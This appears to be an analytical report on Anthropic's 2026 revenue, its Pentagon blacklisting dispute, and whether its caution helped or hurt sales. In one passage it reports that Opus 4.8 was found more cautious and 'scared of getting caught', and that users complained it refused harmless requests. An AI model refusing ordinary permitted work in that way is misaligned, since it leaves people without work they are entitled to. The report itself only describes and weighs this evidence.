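Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue reached $17 billion but the company returned to an operating loss. It lost $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and spent $5 billion on short-term computing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its commitments to buy computing had reached $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, which is far more than it can afford unless it keeps growing quickly.

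### How much was at risk in the Pentagon dispute?

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's $47 billion revenue run rate. Hegseth's February 27 post put much more revenue at risk because it barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

When Anthropic sued in March, its executives estimated the possible damage in sworn statements. The Standard republished a Reuters list of these estimates in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The first row of the table below shows the contract, and the other rows show the executives' estimates. The last row counts "multiple billions" as $2 billion, the lowest amount it could mean.

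| What Anthropic could lose | Amount | Share of February run rate ($14 billion) | Share of May run rate ($47 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two-year Pentagon agreement | at most $100 million a year | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | over $150 million a year | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| All expected public-sector revenue | over $500 million a year | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Revenue across the whole company in 2026 | "multiple billions" | at least 14% | at least 4% |

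Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said he had adjusted the last estimate for how likely each customer was to take "a maximal reading" of the government's actions and stop using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. He expected Anthropic to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers that depended on the Pentagon.

Some customers had already reacted in the ten days between Hegseth's post and the lawsuit. A partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million of expected revenue. The dispute disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut another contract from $10 million to $5 million because of "the situation" with the Pentagon. These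 deals total about $300 million, though Anthropic may have recovered some of them later. The financial companies' reactions are the most telling because these companies had no obvious military work to protect.

The executives' estimates may also leave out the greatest danger. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the Pentagon and sell Claude to their own customers, and Amazon is also Anthropic's main supplier of computing. If these companies had obeyed Hegseth's post literally, Anthropic could have lost much of its sales network and the chips it needs to run Claude. That loss is hard to estimate as a percentage, because Anthropic would have had almost nothing to sell without computing.

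None of this happened, partly because the government's lawyers soon retreated from Hegseth's wording and Judge Lin blocked the ban on March 26. Anthropic's growth in the spring therefore shows that it could do without the Pentagon's business, but not that it could have survived the full ban. When The Next Web wrote in July that Anthropic was "winning anyway", a court order had protected the company for four months of that success.

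### Did customers come because of the refusal?

The Next Web claimed that the traits that isolated Anthropic, caution and a refusal to bend, were "the same ones that built its lead". If so, some customers should have chosen Claude because of those traits. The best evidence comes from consumers. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* cites a finding by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day when OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal. Downloads of Claude rose 51% that weekend, and the app briefly led Apple's download chart.

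It is hard to think of another explanation for such a sudden change on that day. But the 295% increase is relative to the number of people who remove ChatGPT on a normal day, which is probably a tiny share of its users. It also doesn't show how many of the people who removed it ever paid for Claude.

Quartz also cites an analysis of card data covering about 28 million American consumers. New paid subscriptions to Claude rose sharply in the weeks between the first reports of the standoff and Amodei's public refusal on February 26. Some subscribers may have been following the dispute, but Anthropic's Super Bowl ads about advertising in ChatGPT had also just appeared. The card data cannot separate people who admired Anthropic's position on weapons from people who disliked ads.

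Even a large number of new subscribers would have added little to Anthropic's revenue. Based on Sacra's figures, the 40 million smaller customers spent an average of about $230 each in the year to September. At that rate, a million people who joined because of the Pentagon dispute would bring in $230 million a year, or about 0.5% of the May run rate. That is more than the lost contract was worth, so new consumer revenue may have made up for Anthropic's refusal. But it would take many millions of such customers to explain the $38 billion rise in the run rate over five months.

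The timing of Anthropic's business sales could mean that companies admired its refusal, but the spread of Claude Code could also explain it. Anthropic's run rate rose by about half between the end of 2025 and February, then more than doubled by mid-April. Quartz thought the dispute had given Anthropic "a clear moral identity", but it attributed the revenue growth mostly to business customers and named Claude Code as a major driver. The business customers whose reactions to the dispute are on record, a hundred or more, contacted Anthropic because they were worried.

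### Did caution build the lead in some other way?

Caution could have helped Anthropic even if nobody admired its politics, perhaps because safety research makes a better product. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. A programmer who has to rely on code that nobody has fully checked would pay to be told about those flaws, whatever they think about surveillance.

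The same release also shows how caution can make a product worse. Nolan reported that Andon Labs, which tests AI models, found Opus 4.8 weaker than its predecessor on some business tasks and described it as more cautious and "scared of getting caught". Some users complained that it refused harmless requests. A fair test of the claim would need to weigh both effects, and the public evidence doesn't allow that.

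Caution may also have attracted the people who built Claude. Neil Mehta of Greenoaks, which co-led the May funding round, said that Anthropic's culture, mission and commercial momentum had "reinforced each other", and that its researchers worked with unusual clarity of purpose. Mehta had just invested in the company, but his account is a plausible explanation of why a talented engineer might choose Anthropic over a competitor that paid as well. However, it concerns Anthropic's general reputation for safety, which was years old by 2026, so it is not evidence that the clash with the Pentagon brought in recruits. The same reputation can also drive staff away. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, identifies the researcher who resigned in September as Jacob Coxon, who wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

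OpenAI is the obvious comparison, because it stated similar limits and then signed the Pentagon's clause. It still completed a $122 billion funding round in March, the month after it signed, and it plans its own stock market listing for 2027. Some consumers removed ChatGPT in protest, but this evidently did little to deter investors. OpenAI's experience suggests that refusing the clause was not necessary for commercial success.

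Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz thought it had done badly relative to OpenAI. He blamed disappointing Claude models, an impressive new model from OpenAI, and possibly a seasonal dip in use. Anthropic had not become less cautious or more willing to compromise with the Pentagon in those months. Its lead seems to have depended more on whose models programmers preferred at the time than on these positions.

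Mowshowitz also mentioned problems with how Fable stores customers' data. Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which is awkward for a business that does not want its supplier to keep anything. If that put buyers off, a safety measure was directly reducing Anthropic's sales.

These comparisons count against the stronger versions of The Next Web's claim but cannot settle it. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they differ in almost everything, including their products, customers, computing supply and leaders. To measure how much caution contributed, we would want to compare Anthropic with a company that had the same coding tools and business customers but a chief executive who accepted any terms the Pentagon proposed. OpenAI is a poor substitute because it started with a huge consumer business and turned seriously to coding and business customers later.

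Anthropic's caution does not explain much about its success by itself, because in hindsight it can easily explain either a lead or a lag. Journalists in 2026 used it to explain why Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, but after the company held back its early language model in 2022, a journalist could have used it to explain why Anthropic was behind.

Better evidence could come from Anthropic's sales staff, who presumably know why at least some customers chose or rejected Claude, or from a survey asking business buyers how much a supplier's politics affected their decision. Researchers could also compare how spending changed after February 27 at companies with military contracts and at similar companies without them. If customers without military contracts had increased their spending on Claude much more than on other models, the refusal would look like a commercial advantage. Until someone publishes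 such figures, the business focus and the coding tools explain Anthropic's growth better than the refusal does.

### What the disputes cost Anthropic

Anthropic quickly lost much of its federal business. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, agencies began dropping Claude on the day of Trump's post. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and within days the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies cut off or cancelled access. The agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. Lin's orders later allowed civilian agencies to use Claude again, but by September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other companies' models.

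Losing the chance to grow in the public sector may matter more to Anthropic than losing the contracts themselves. Its public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December and January, and the company expected this business to grow to billions of dollars over the next five years. OpenAI, Google and xAI can now compete for that work inside the Pentagon without Anthropic.

In the October filing for its share sale, Anthropic still warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risk warnings in a filing of roughly 300. Companies list every danger they can think of because shareholders may sue over one they left out, so we cannot judge from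 the warning how likely the damage is. But the warning does match what happened to the bank negotiations in March.

Customers also complained about Claude's price and restrictions. The restrictions result at least partly from Anthropic's caution. The June shutdown had also shown Fable users that they could lose the model without warning. The price is harder to connect to the policy disputes. Businesses paid it because they thought Claude was better, and they could stop once a cheaper model was good enough.

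Some of Anthropic's other problems in 2026 also affected its competitors. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, but said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. OpenAI faced the same inquiry even though it had compromised with the Pentagon and signed the open-weights letter.

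Anthropic's size has also brought it a different kind of critic. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Amodei in October to warn that the listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, Stan reported. Her party will control both chambers of Congress from January.
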